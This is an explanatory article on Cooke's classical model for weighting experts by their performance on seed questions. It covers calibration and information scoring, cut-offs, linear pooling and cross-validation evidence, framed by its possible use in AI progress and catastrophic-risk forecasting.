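# Cooke's classical model in AI forecasting and catastrophic-risk estimation

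## Expert elicitation and weights earned on test questions

Cooke's classical model combines the probability judgments of several experts into one. Each expert answers a set of test questions as well as the questions of interest, and the model gives more weight to the judgments of those who do well on the test. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who taught at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, developed it with colleagues in the 1980s. It is a form of expert elicitation, which covers any formal procedure for obtaining and combining experts' probability judgments. Estimates of how fast artificial intelligence (AI) will progress, or of the chance that it causes a catastrophe, also rely heavily on expert opinion, so people who make them face the same problem of how much weight to give each expert.

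### Why analysts ask experts

Analysts turn to experts when a decision needs a number that the data cannot supply. *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke 2018) gives three examples to show when this is appropriate. Expert judgment is unnecessary for the speed of light in a vacuum, because anyone with the equipment can measure it. It is useless for the behavior of a god, because no science has relevant measurements. It is appropriate for the toxicity of a new substance in humans, because an experiment to settle the question is possible in principle but not in practice. Colson and Cooke also caution that there may be no predictive expertise to draw on if an outcome depends largely on human behavior. That caution is relevant to AI, where much depends on what companies and governments choose to do.

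A single best guess doesn't show how unsure an expert is, so most formal procedures ask for more. In the classical model, experts usually give three values for each unknown quantity, which they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values are called quantiles. For the highest water level in the port of Rotterdam in 2050, an expert might answer 3, 3.5 and 4.5 meters. That expert thinks the level is as likely to be above 3.5 meters as below it, and has a 90% chance of being between 3 and 4.5 meters.

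### Eminence and plain averages

The simplest approach is to use the estimates of the most respected person in the field. In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) tested whether respect predicts performance. They ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand with 123 specialists in medicine, ecology, and animal and plant health. Participants privately rated how well they and each other would do on factual questions from their field, then answered five to ten such questions. Self-ratings correlated at 0.85 with the average rating from peers, even though some groups were mostly strangers who had heard about a minute of introduction from each person.

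Peer ratings did not correlate significantly with accuracy in any of the six workshops, either before or after the group discussed its answers. The groups were small and the tests short, so the workshops could have missed a modest correlation, and in most of them higher-rated people did tend to be more accurate. Still, a correlation that weak is a poor reason to rely on one person and ignore the rest. In all but one workshop, the group's average after discussion was about as accurate as the most eminent member's answers, or more accurate. This comparison somewhat favors the group, because Burgman and colleagues used the eminent member's answers from before the discussion.

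Relying on one expert also causes political trouble. Cooke and Goossens (1999) point out in *Procedures Guide for Structured Expert Judgment* that any single expert's view will suit some interested parties and hurt others, so the decision-maker can be accused of partiality. Looking for a disinterested expert does not help much, because experts have jobs and financial obligations, and they would disagree even without them.

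The obvious alternative is to ask many people and average their answers, giving each expert the same weight. This equal weighting is the usual standard of comparison for more elaborate schemes. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, note that it often performs quite well against them, though not always, and Cooke and Goossens prefer it in the absence of something better. They see two drawbacks. One expert whose answers lie far from everyone else's can shift the average a long way, with no record of performance to justify that influence. And as the panel grows, the average tends to spread out until it is too vague to be much use.

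Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 studies from 2006 to early 2015 in which experts had answered test questions. Only 87 of the 320 experts gave quantiles that fit the true answers well enough to pass a statistical test at the customary 5% level. Equal weighting gives the other 233 just as much weight. Averaging partly compensates for their errors, because several narrow ranges in different places combine into one wide range, and this is probably part of why equal weighting performs as well as it does.

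Experts' weights can be based on peer ratings, citation counts or past performance. In the few studies that Colson and Cooke review, peer ratings followed experience and publications rather than performance, even though people in a field know each other's work. Weights from citation counts did no better, and in one comparison they could produce combined answers with very poor statistical accuracy. Hanea and colleagues advise against unequal weights on any basis except past performance at similar tasks, so experts have to be tested before they can be weighted unequally.

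### Testing the experts

In the classical model, experts answer two kinds of question. A target question is one the study is meant to answer, and its true answer is unknown. A seed question is a test question from the same field whose answer the analyst knows or will soon learn, but the expert doesn't know.

Rothlisberger and colleagues (2012), in a study that Colson and Cooke describe in detail, used the judgments of nine experts to estimate how much damage invasive species arriving by ship had done to fishing and other uses of the North American Great Lakes. Some of the 41 target questions were about what fish catches and water costs would have been if the St. Lawrence Seaway had never opened to ocean shipping, which nobody can observe. The 13 seed questions were about the actual figures for 2006, such as the weight of the commercial catch and the number of days people spent sportfishing.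 Government agencies released those figures only after the experts had answered.

The analyst first looks for calibration, meaning that true answers fall between an expert's quantiles about as often as the expert said they would. In an example from Colson and Cooke, an expert answers ten seed questions, each with a range that should have a 90% chance of containing the truth. On average, one true answer in ten should fall outside. An expert with well-calibrated ranges would still have three or more misses about 7% of the time, so three misses are only a warning. Four or more would happen only about 1% of the time, and five or more about 0.2%, so at that point it is reasonable to conclude that the expert is overconfident and the ranges are too narrow. The calibration score is a probability of this kind, but it also takes account of how the true answers fall on either side of the 50% quantile.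 An expert whose medians are nearly always too low will score badly even if the ranges are wide enough.

An expert could score well on calibration just by giving wide ranges, so the model also measures informativeness, which is how narrow an expert's distributions are compared with a flat one. If the unknown is the share of a population exposed to some hazard, a range of 5% to 10% is far more useful than 3% to 90%, provided the expert is well calibrated. An expert's performance weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if calibration falls below a cut-off. In practice calibration dominates the product, so an expert can't make up for bad misses by giving very narrow ranges.

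The combined distribution, which the technical literature calls the "decision maker", is the weighted average of the experts' distributions. In the Great Lakes study, the experts' calibration scores ran from 0.45 down to about one in a billion, and two of the nine experts received all the weight. Their combined distribution scored 0.93 for calibration, against 0.04 for equal weighting. The two methods gave similar middle estimates, but the equally weighted ranges were on average 34% wider. The calibration scores come from the same 13 questions that set the weights, which favors performance weighting. A fair comparison needs questions that were not used to set the weights.

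The weights are useful only if doing well on seed questions predicts doing well on target questions. TU Delft's *Introduction to expert judgment*, a set of teaching notes, lists this as an assumption of the method. In an early experiment, experienced teachers at a technical training institution were clearly better than their students on technical questions, in both calibration and informativeness, but the two groups did about equally well on general knowledge. This suggests the assumption can fail when seed questions are too general. Asking experts the population of Venice would do little to identify who understands reactors, so the analyst has to find questions close to the real subject.

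It is unclear how closely seed questions must resemble the target questions, and Hanea and colleagues say that little is known about what makes a good seed question. In an interview in *Building on Foundations* (Cooke, 2021), Cooke repeats his stock reply to doubters, asking whether they would give equal weight on the targets to an expert who was accurate and informative on the seed questions and one who was wildly overconfident. Most people would not, and the reply shifts some of the burden of proof onto the doubter. But it works best when the seed questions resemble the targets, which is exactly what the doubter disputes. The reply is much less persuasive in fields where nobody can write seed questions that look much like the target.

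### Where the method came from

The problem arose in nuclear safety. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published its Reactor Safety Study, which documented the experts' individual estimates and showed how far apart they were. Later nuclear studies recorded the experts' reasoning and averaged their distributions with equal weights. In a 1988 paper, Cooke, Mendel and Thijs proposed scoring experts against real data, and Cooke set out the full theory in his 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*. The model is called "classical" because it borrows terms from classical statistics.

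The method got its standard form during the 1990s, when the European Commission and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission jointly studied the computer models that predict how radioactive material from a reactor accident would spread through the air, settle on land, enter food and cause cancer. The procedures guide by Cooke and Goossens came out of that work. It is dated June 1999, and the European Communities published it in 2000.

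The guide defends the method on grounds of both accuracy and what Cooke and Goossens call rational consensus, in which the interested parties agree on how to select and combine the experts before anyone sees the results. A party that dislikes the results then has to explain what was wrong with the method and why it agreed to it. They argue that parties can commit in advance only if the method meets four conditions: outsiders must be able to check and reproduce the results, nobody may prejudge the experts, the scoring must reward experts for stating their real beliefs, and there must be some test against observed facts. The last condition is why the method needs seed questions.

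### What decides how much each person counts

Several other procedures collect expert forecasts and are easy to confuse. The quickest way to tell them apart is by what determines each person's weight.

An ordinary survey gives every respondent equal weight, but some views still count more than others because of who is invited and who replies.

A Delphi study runs in rounds. Experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's anonymous answers, and may then revise their own. They formally have equal weight, but an expert who holds firm while the others move closer ends up with more influence, whether or not that expert knows more. According to *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024), studies that aim for consensus have defined it as anything from 51% to 80% agreement, while the version developed by the European Food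 Safety Authority ends after a fixed number of rounds, with a recommendation to combine the answers mathematically. The Sheffield method goes further toward agreement. A facilitator brings the experts together and asks them to agree on the distribution that a rational, impartial observer would hold after hearing the discussion, so the result depends largely on how well the experts persuade one another.

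The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) is a modified Delphi procedure that does not require consensus. Experts answer privately, discuss their differences, and answer privately again, and the analyst then combines the second set of answers. The protocol does not specify how to weight them. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) asked 76 people about 14 future measurements on the Great Barrier Reef and pooled the answers without performance weights. The pooled answers nearly always outperformed individual answers, and discussion improved them further. Analysts can also apply classical-model weights to the second-round answers, so IDEA can serve as an alternative to Cooke's method or as a way of preparing answers for it.

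Forecasting tournaments come closest to the classical model because they also give people influence based on their accuracy. Participants forecast current events over months or years, and the organizers score them as the events resolve. Cooke describes the best-known case, Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, as eliminating people until a small group of "superforecasters" remained, and he counts elimination as a form of performance weighting. A tournament needs many forecasters and a long stream of questions that resolve, which in Cooke's view rules it out for science and engineering problems. The classical model needs only perhaps ten seed questions and a handful of specialists, but this gives it a much shorter track record for each of them.

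Soares and colleagues call Cooke's approach "meritocratic" and equal weighting "egalitarian". The appropriate choice depends partly on who is making the decision. In *Introduction and Overview of Structured Expert Judgement*, French, Hanea and colleagues (2021) argue that members of a group making its own decision have a fair claim to an equal say, but that this claim does not extend to experts who are only advising someone else. Evidence on relative accuracy is limited, and as of 2021 Hanea and colleagues knew of no well-powered experiment that had directly compared the classical model, IDEA and the Sheffield method.

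French and colleagues put the number of published studies using the classical model at over 150. Many concern natural and industrial hazards, including those involving volcanoes, dikes, nuclear plants and aircraft. A search of the literature published up to December 2026 found no study that applied the model to AI progress or AI-caused catastrophe.

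## How experts are scored, weighted and combined

In this invented example of how the weights are calculated, three experts, A, B and C, have each answered 20 seed questions.

### Calibration

An expert's 5%, 50% (median) and 95% quantiles divide the possible answers to a question into four bins. The probabilities the expert assigns to these bins, from the lowest bin to the highest, are p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05).

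After N seed questions, the analyst counts how many true answers fell into each bin and divides by N. This gives the observed frequencies, s = (s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄). The model measures the gap between s and p by their relative entropy, also known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

I(s, p) = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)

An empty bin contributes zero to the relative entropy. The relative entropy is zero when the observed frequencies match the stated ones, and it grows as the difference between them increases. Multiplying it by 2N gives the test statistic, T = 2N × I(s, p).

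If the expert's probabilities are correct, and the true answers fall into the bins independently of one another, T approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. (There are four bins, but the frequencies must add up to one, so only three can vary freely.) The calibration score is the probability that a variable with this distribution would be at least as large as T:

Cal = P(χ²₃ ≥ T)

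The calibration score is the p-value for the hypothesis that the expert's probabilities are right. A score near zero means that a well-calibrated expert would almost never do this badly by chance. Some studies also ask for 25% and 75% quantiles, which makes six bins and 5 degrees of freedom, but the calculation is otherwise the same.

With 20 questions, a perfectly calibrated expert has 1, 9, 9 and 1 true answers in the four bins. Expert A has this record, so T is zero and the calibration score is 1.0. Expert C's counts are 2, 8, 8 and 2, which makes the relative entropy about 0.044, T about 1.8 and the score about 0.62. Expert B's counts are 4, 6, 6 and 4. Eight true answers fell outside B's 90% ranges, when about two should have, so T is about 12.4 and the score is about 0.006.

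Experts lose points if their ranges miss too often, if the ranges are so wide that they never miss, or if too many of the true answers fall on one side of their medians. An expert whose ranges caught all 20 answers, with ten on each side of the median, would score about 0.24. An expert with one miss at each end, but with 16 of the 20 true answers above the median, would score about 0.03.

The scores are less precise than they look. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, point out that with ten seed questions the highest possible score is 0.83, because a perfect score would require half an answer to fall outside the expert's range at each end. A score of 1.0 needs at least 20 questions. They also describe two experts who gave the same answers to ten questions, except that four of one expert's medians were exactly right. The model counts a true answer that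 equals the median as falling below it, which distorted this expert's bin counts and reduced the score from 0.83 to 0.39. Hanea and Nane advise treating any score above a threshold such as 0.05 as good and giving little importance to differences above it. But the weights are proportional to the scores, so if the two experts were about equally informative, the one with the better medians would get less than half the other's weight.

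The chi-squared distribution is also accurate only when there are many questions. With ten questions, the expected number of answers in each outer bin is 0.5, while a common rule of thumb is five. Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, accepts that ten questions can reveal only large differences between experts. He considers this a reasonable compromise because differences within panels are usually large and experts have limited patience.

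The score also depends on the number of questions, N. If B had answered ten questions with the same proportions (2, 3, 3 and 2), the score would have been about 0.10 instead of 0.006, enough to pass the usual 5% test. Analysts who compare experts from different studies therefore first recalculate the scores as if everyone had answered the same number of questions. Recalculating is not enough when seed questions share a common cause, because the test then counts one surprise as several (Calleo, 2026, *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*).

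### Information

To score informativeness, the analyst turns each expert's three quantiles into a full distribution, which needs end points. For each question, the analyst finds the smallest interval that contains every panelist's quantiles and, for a seed question, the true answer. The analyst then extends this interval by 10% of its length at each end to get the intrinsic range. The expert's probability is spread evenly within each bin, which adds as little as possible to what the expert said.

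If the panel's quantiles for the highest water level at Rotterdam in 2050 run from 3 to 5 meters, the intrinsic range extends that interval by 10% of its length at each end, to 2.8 and 5.2 meters. The distribution for the expert who gave 3, 3.5 and 4.5 meters then has 5% of its probability between 2.8 and 3 meters, 45% between 3 and 3.5, 45% between 3.5 and 4.5, and 5% between 4.5 and 5.2.

The information score compares this distribution with a flat one over the same range. If the four bins take up shares r₁, r₂, r₃ and r₄ of the intrinsic range, the score for the question is:

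Inf = 0.05 ln(0.05/r₁) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₂) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₃) + 0.05 ln(0.05/r₄)

In the Rotterdam example the shares are about 8%, 21%, 42% and 29%, and the score is about 0.27. An expert whose bins took up 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the range would have a flat distribution and score zero. The expert's information score is the average over all the seed questions. Unlike calibration, information depends on the true answer only when that answer stretches the intrinsic range, so the analyst can also calculate it for target questions.

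An expert's information score depends on the rest of the panel. If another expert joined and gave a 95% quantile of 9 meters, the intrinsic range would widen to between 2.4 and 9.6 meters, and the Rotterdam expert's unchanged answer would score about 1.2. Information scores can therefore be compared within a panel but not between studies.

The score also depends on how the expert spreads probability within the 90% range, not just on how narrow the range is. Hanea and Nane give examples on a scale from 0 to 100%. Quantiles of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55, and quantiles of 40, 50 and 60, which halve the range, score 1.14. But quantiles of 15, 17 and 75 score 1.15, even though their range is three times as wide as 40 to 60, because the expert has put 45% of the probability between 15 and 17.

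When the experts' answers span several orders of magnitude, the analyst compares them with a distribution that is flat on a logarithmic scale. Hanea and Nane suggest doing this above about four orders of magnitude, and acknowledge that this choice comes from experience rather than theory. When percentages are very small, an expert may give 0% as the 5% quantile, or the same number for two quantiles, which would leave a bin with no width and make the information score infinite. If asking the expert to reconsider doesn't help, analysts usually shift the answer by a tiny amount, such as 10⁻⁸, and the size of that shift affects the score.

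### The product

Before scaling, an expert's performance weight is:

w = Cal × Inf, if Cal is at least α; otherwise w = 0

Here α is the cut-off. The analyst divides each expert's w by the panel's total so the weights add up to one. With no cut-off, the results for the invented panel are as follows.

| Expert | True answers in each bin | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
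| A | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 44% |
| B | 4, 6, 6, 4 | 0.006 | 1.8 | 0.01 | 1% |
| C | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 0.62 | 1.2 | 0.74 | 55% |

B is the most informative of the three but has almost no influence. To earn as much weight as A, B would need an information score of about 100, but the scores Hanea and Nane plotted for 322 experts all fell between 0.25 and 3.81.

Within real panels, too, information scores typically vary by a factor of less than three, according to Cooke, while calibration scores vary by several orders of magnitude. In the 49 studies covered by *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, a technical appendix, the best and worst calibration scores in a panel generally differ by a factor of at least 10,000. Information matters mostly between experts with similar calibration. For example, A is better calibrated than C, but C gets more weight because C's answers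 are twice as informative.

Cooke concedes that neither the laws of probability nor the theory of scoring determines how to combine experts. He compares the problem to designing a bicycle, which obeys Newton's laws but doesn't follow from them. He wanted a measure of spread that didn't depend on the units, wasn't sensitive to the tails of the distributions (which experts' answers barely constrain), and changed slowly enough for calibration to dominate the weights. Someone who cared more about narrow answers could reasonably have designed a different formula.

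### The cut-off

The cut-off is meant to reward honesty. A scoring rule is "strictly proper" if experts can maximize their expected score only by stating what they believe. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, proves that the product, with a cut-off, has this property in the long run. As the number of seed questions grows, an expert who states true beliefs can still expect a positive score. For an expert who states anything else, T tends to grow without limit, so calibration eventually falls below the cut-off and the weight becomes zero. Narrow ranges cannot make up for the poor calibration, because the proof assumes that the information score is bounded.

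The proof also assumes that the expert regards the questions as independent. Its guarantee applies in the long run, so it is weaker in practice, when there are only 10 or 20 questions. Calleo notes critics' objection that the calibration score is not a proper scoring rule.

Some scores, such as the Brier score, which weather forecasters use, are strictly proper for every single question. Cooke objects that they can hide bad calibration. Someone who gives a 50% chance of heads on each of 100 coin tosses gets the same total score whether the coin lands heads 50 times or 100 times. This is a fair point about measuring calibration, but it is less convincing as a reason not to rank experts this way, since anyone who had expected mostly heads would have scored much better if all 100 tosses landed heads.

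Scoring theory requires a cut-off but doesn't determine its value. Analysts usually choose the value that gives the best combined distribution. The combined distribution has its own 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for each seed question, so the analyst can score it in the same way as an expert's. The analyst tries each expert's calibration score as the cut-off and keeps the one for which the combined distribution has the highest product of calibration and information scores.

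In the invented panel, this means comparing A alone, A with C, and all three experts together. C alone isn't an option, even though C has the highest product, because the cut-off applies only to calibration and A is better calibrated. The bin counts aren't enough to determine which option would score highest, because that depends on where the true answers fall within each combined distribution.

Cooke rejects having a computer search directly for the weights that give the best combined distribution because, on real data, those weights generally don't reflect how well the individual experts did. An expert's influence would look haphazard, and experts might be tempted to distort their answers.

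Cooke says the analyst can, instead of optimizing the cut-off, fix it at a conventional level, such as 0.05 or 0.01, or set it so low that every expert gets some weight. If the analyst decides to include every expert only after seeing the results, the scoring rule is no longer strictly proper.

An optimized cut-off often leaves very few experts with any weight. In 15 of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke reviewed, it gave one expert all the weight. They explain that this usually happens because adding anyone else would only dilute the best expert's answers, but a decision-maker who commissioned a whole panel still has reason to ask how secure that expert's lead was. Experts with zero weight can still affect the result, because their quantiles help to set the intrinsic ranges. In an ice-sheet panel that Hanea and Nane describe, only two experts had any weight, yet removing one of the zero-weight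 experts reduced the combined distribution's calibration score from 0.7 to 0.3.

A large weight doesn't necessarily mean an expert is well calibrated. Calleo reanalyzed a study of political violence in which all 15 experts had calibration scores below 0.001. The optimized cut-off fell to about 0.00002, and one expert received 98% of the weight. That expert did better than the other 14 but would still have failed any ordinary test of calibration.

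The procedure can also miss the best available combination. In a defense study that Hanea and Nane describe, three experts tied for the highest possible calibration score on 13 questions. No cut-off could separate them, so all three received weight, and their combined distribution scored worse than the best expert alone. Leaving out one particular expert of the three fixed the problem. Hanea and Nane suspect that correlations between the experts' answers caused the low score, but they don't know what kind of correlation has this effect.

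### The combined distribution

The last step is a weighted average called a linear pool. If Fₑ(x) is the probability that expert e gives to the true answer being below x, and wₑ is that expert's scaled weight, the combined probability is:

F(x) = w₁F₁(x) + w₂F₂(x) + … + wₙFₙ(x)

The calculation averages the experts' probabilities rather than their quantiles. Suppose two equally weighted experts estimate a percentage. One gives quantiles of 5, 15 and 25, and the other gives 40, 50 and 60. Averaging the quantiles produces 22.5, 32.5 and 42.5, a confident answer centered on a region that both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging the distributions over the full scale from 0 to 100 gives a 90% range from about 6 to 59, which preserves the disagreement.

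The narrower range can be poorly calibrated. Cooke tested equally weighted quantile averages on the seed questions of 33 studies, and in 18 of them the result failed the 5% test of calibration. Logarithmic pooling, which multiplies the experts' distributions together, has a similar drawback. When the distributions barely overlap, it can concentrate probability in the gap between them, according to *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* (2025), a review of expert elicitation in clinical trials.

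The weights described so far are global, meaning that each expert has the same weight on every question. The model also allows item-specific weights, which multiply the expert's calibration score by the information score for the question at hand:

wₑ,ᵢ = Calₑ × Infₑ,ᵢ, with the same cut-off

With item weights, an expert who knows little about a question can give a wide range and lose influence on that question alone. If C's information score fell from 1.2 to 0.6 on one target question, C's weight before scaling would halve there and stay the same elsewhere. This works only if experts can tell which questions they know more about. Hanea and Nane compared item and global weights on the seed questions of 74 studies. Item weights gave a more informative combined distribution in 57% of the studies but a better calibrated one in only 21%, and the product of the two scores improved in 41%. Analysts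 generally use global weights unless item weights do much better.

### From quantities to the probability of an event

Suppose the invented panel also estimates the probability of some catastrophe. A says 2%, B says 30% and C says 5%. Equal weighting gives (2 + 30 + 5)/3, or about 12%. The performance weights give 0.44 × 2 + 0.01 × 30 + 0.55 × 5, or about 4%. A cut-off that excluded B would reduce this to 3.7%, and one that left only A would give 2%.

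Nearly all the difference between 12% and 4% comes from B, who supplies ten of the 12 percentage points under equal weighting and about a quarter of a point under performance weighting. B lost this influence because B's ranges for measurable quantities were too narrow. That doesn't show that 30% is too high, since someone equally overconfident about those quantities could just as well have said 0.1%, and that answer would have received the same low weight.

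Using the weights here means assuming that people who are good at giving ranges for quantities are also good at giving probabilities for events. This goes beyond the model's usual assumption that performance on seed questions predicts performance on target questions. Hanea and Nane recommend asking seed questions in exactly the same format as the target questions and advise against mixing quantities with yes-or-no events in one study. They see no reason to expect skill at one kind of task to carry over to another, and they cite two studies in which experts who were better at giving quantiles for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on each other. Neither study tested event probabilities, so the studies show only that skill can fail to transfer.

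Small probabilities are especially hard to test with quantiles. Each question asks the expert for a 5th and a 95th percentile, and the true value should fall outside that range 10% of the time. A well-calibrated expert will therefore have about two such surprises in 20 questions, which is almost no evidence of whether the expert can tell a 2% risk from a 0.1% risk.

The alternative is to weight experts by their performance on yes-or-no seed questions. Cooke proposed a version of the model for this in 1991, but Hanea and Nane report that analysts have rarely used it, that Excalibur, the model's standard software, doesn't include it, and that it needs many more seed questions to give reliable scores. If the questions are about rare events, for example, 20 of them could barely distinguish A's 2% from C's 5%. If 20 unrelated events each had a 2% chance of happening, there would be a 67% chance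 that none happened. If each had a 5% chance, there would still be a 36% chance that none did.

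## Whether the weights improve predictions

The most direct way to test performance weights is to wait for the answers to the target questions and see which combined distribution did best, but analysts can seldom do this. Colson and Cooke report that analysts later collected true answers in only two of the 45 studies completed by 2006, and in none of the 33 studies from the following years.

Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, describe a study of real-estate risk that came close to a direct test. Three portfolio managers and two risk analysts estimated office rents. The 16 seed questions were about rent indexes for large Dutch cities, and the target questions were about rents on the investment firm's own properties, which became known a year later. One portfolio manager received all the weight. Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, gives separate scores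 for two halves of this study's questions, which appear to be the seeds and the targets. If so, the weighted answers to the target questions had a calibration score of 0.35, against 0.18 for equal weighting, and were four times as informative. But this was one panel of five people, and the seeds were very similar to the targets. Nearly all the other evidence comes from seed questions alone.

### Scoring on the questions that set the weights

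The simplest comparison is in-sample. The analyst calculates the weights from all the seed questions, then scores the performance-weighted and equally weighted distributions on those same questions.

Scoring the weighted combination on the same questions used to set the weights makes the method look better than it is. If ten experts were equally skilled, one would still score best on a short test by luck and get the most weight, so the combination's score would partly reflect that luck rather than skill. The optimized cut-off inflates the score further, because the analyst chooses it to maximize the score on these questions.

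In-sample results are therefore very good. Cooke and Goossens reviewed the TU Delft database, which covers 45 panels and 521 experts. Performance weighting had a higher combined score (calibration times information) than equal weighting in every panel except one on ammonia. In 27 panels it also beat the best single expert, and in 15 it gave that expert all the weight. In a panel of four experts on how radioactive material moves through soil, every expert and every combination had a calibration score of about 0.0001, which Cooke and Goossens attribute to the small panel and bad luck.

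Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, found much the same in 33 later studies. Performance weighting outperformed equal weighting in 32 of them, and its combined score was typically 3.4 times as high. They point out that better performance isn't guaranteed even in-sample. Without the optimized cut-off, performance weighting was less well calibrated than equal weighting in 30% of the studies.

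### Holding questions back

Cross-validation removes the in-sample advantage by testing the weights on seed questions that weren't used to set them. With ten seed questions, the analyst might set two aside, calculate the weights and cut-off from the other eight, and then score both combined distributions on the two set aside. The analyst repeats this for every possible pair, 45 in all, and averages the scores.

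Robert Clemen, a decision analyst at Duke University, was the first to press the question of how the model performs out of sample. *Comment on Cooke's classical method* (2008) tested it on 14 studies by removing one seed question at a time and predicting it from the rest. Performance weighting did better in nine of the 14, which is weak evidence because chance alone would produce nine or more wins about one time in five. Lin and Cheng, of Yuan Ze University in Taiwan, then applied the same technique to more of the database. In 2008 they found a significant advantage for performance weighting in 28 studies, but *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model* (2009) found no significant difference in 40 studies. Colson and Cooke question Lin and Cheng's results because some of the figures differ widely from those published for the same studies.

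Cooke checked half of Clemen's numbers and confirmed them, but argued that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weighting. Removing a question that an expert got badly wrong improves that expert's record on the remaining questions, so the expert gets more weight in predicting the removed question. This happens with each question, and the bias accumulates when the analyst pools the predictions and scores them together. The argument is plausible for a calibration score, which depends on all the predictions at once, but it would not apply to an error measure averaged over independent questions.

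Cooke preferred to split the seed questions in half and use each half to predict the other. Thirteen studies had enough questions for this, which gave 26 runs, and performance weighting won 20 of them. Cooke puts the probability of this happening by chance at 0.0012, but that is the probability of 21 or more wins. For 20 or more it is about 0.005. Even that figure overstates the evidence, because the two runs for each study use the same experts and questions. Performance weighting won both runs in nine of the 13 studies, equal weighting won both in two, and each method won one run in the other two.

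The largest tests use 80% of the seed questions to set the weights. Colson and Cooke chose this share because smaller sets often can't distinguish good experts from bad ones and produce weights that differ greatly from those in the full study. Performance weighting did better than equal weighting in 26 of their 33 studies. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) extended the test to 49 studies in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, and performance weighting did better in 42. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of performance weighting doing better that often would be about two in ten million.

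Across the 49 studies, the combined score with performance weights was typically 1.63 times the score with equal weights, well below the ratio of 3.4 that Colson and Cooke found in-sample for 33 of these studies. All of the gain came from narrower ranges, as the average calibration score on held-out questions was lower with performance weights (0.43) than with equal weights (0.54). Cooke and colleagues consider this loss small relative to the gain, since a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average about 0.5 and doubling the information score roughly halves the width of the 90% ranges.

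Whether the loss in calibration is small depends on how well the test can detect overconfidence. A test with two held-out questions detects very little, because the calibration score can take only five different values. On such tests a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average about 0.56, and one whose 90% ranges missed the truth 30% of the time would still average about 0.40. The second forecaster would need to be only 1.4 times as informative to win on the combined score. A decision-maker who worries most about surprises should therefore be cautious about the 42 wins. Cooke's split-half runs held back more questions, which makes them a better test of calibration. Performance weighting was better calibrated in 13 of those runs and worse in seven, with six ties, so the narrower ranges did not generally make calibration worse.

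Cooke and colleagues also found that the gain from performance weights depended more on the quality of the best expert than on the size of the panel or the number of seed questions. Where that expert's calibration score was above 0.5, the combined score was typically 2.1 times as high with performance weights as with equal weights, compared with 1.2 times in the other studies. An analyst can do little in advance to secure such an expert, beyond recruiting widely.

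### Single best estimates

Some decision-makers want only one number. The classical model doesn't reward experts for having medians close to the truth, so its weights aren't guaranteed to make that number more accurate. Cooke reports that an early experiment found no significant difference between performance weighting and equal weighting.

Later results were better. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019), a working paper on the same 49 studies, compares three ways of getting a single estimate with a baseline. The baseline is the equally weighted average of the experts' medians, which is roughly what an analyst gets by asking everyone for a best guess and averaging the answers. For each question, the paper divides the baseline's error by the alternative's error, then takes the geometric mean of these ratios over all questions.

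| Way of getting one estimate | Reported improvement over the baseline | Equivalent cut in typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Median of the performance-weighted distribution | 58% | 37% |
| Performance-weighted average of the experts' medians | 43% | 30% |
| Median of the equally weighted distribution | 29% | 22% |

An improvement of 58% means that the baseline's error was typically 1.58 times the better method's, so the better method cut the error by about 37%, not 58%. In the published version of 2020, the 58% became 65% and the 29% became 46%.

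Much of this improvement comes from combining the experts' distributions instead of averaging their medians, and doesn't depend on the weights. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true answer was 200. The average of their medians was 533 because a few very high answers pulled it up, while the medians of the equally weighted and performance-weighted distributions were both close to 200. A fair test of the weights compares those two distributions. Performance weighting reduces the typical error relative to the equally weighted median by about 12% on the 2020 figures and about 18% on the 2019 figures. Neither version describes testing the weights on questions that weren't used to set them for this comparison, so the true gain is probably smaller.

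Some held-out evidence also covers medians. Colson and Cooke cite work by Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani, who tried every possible way of splitting the seed questions in the older Delft studies. The performance-weighted median was closer to the truth in 74% of 75 million predictions. The percentage is informative, but the number of predictions is not, because they reuse the same few hundred questions.

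### Shuffling the experts

In *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, Hanea, McBride and colleagues discuss Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe's view that lasting differences between experts are too hard to measure to base weights on. An expert may score badly because of tiredness, distraction or an unlucky set of questions, and if such factors explained all the differences in scores, the weights would be noise.

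In *Are Performance Weights Beneficial?*, Marti, Mazzuchi and Cooke devised a test of this idea, which they call the random expert hypothesis. Cooke and colleagues then ran it on the 49 studies. For a panel of 15 experts, for example, they randomly assigned the 15 answers to 15 imaginary experts, separately for each seed question. Each imaginary expert then had a mix of different people's answers, while the set of answers to each question stayed the same. They repeated this 1,000 times for each study and scored every shuffled panel.

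If experts differed only by chance, a real panel would look like any of its shuffled versions. If some experts are consistently better than others, shuffling should spread their good answers across the panel and leave it with mediocre records. Mediocre records usually get calibration scores close to zero, so the average score should fall.

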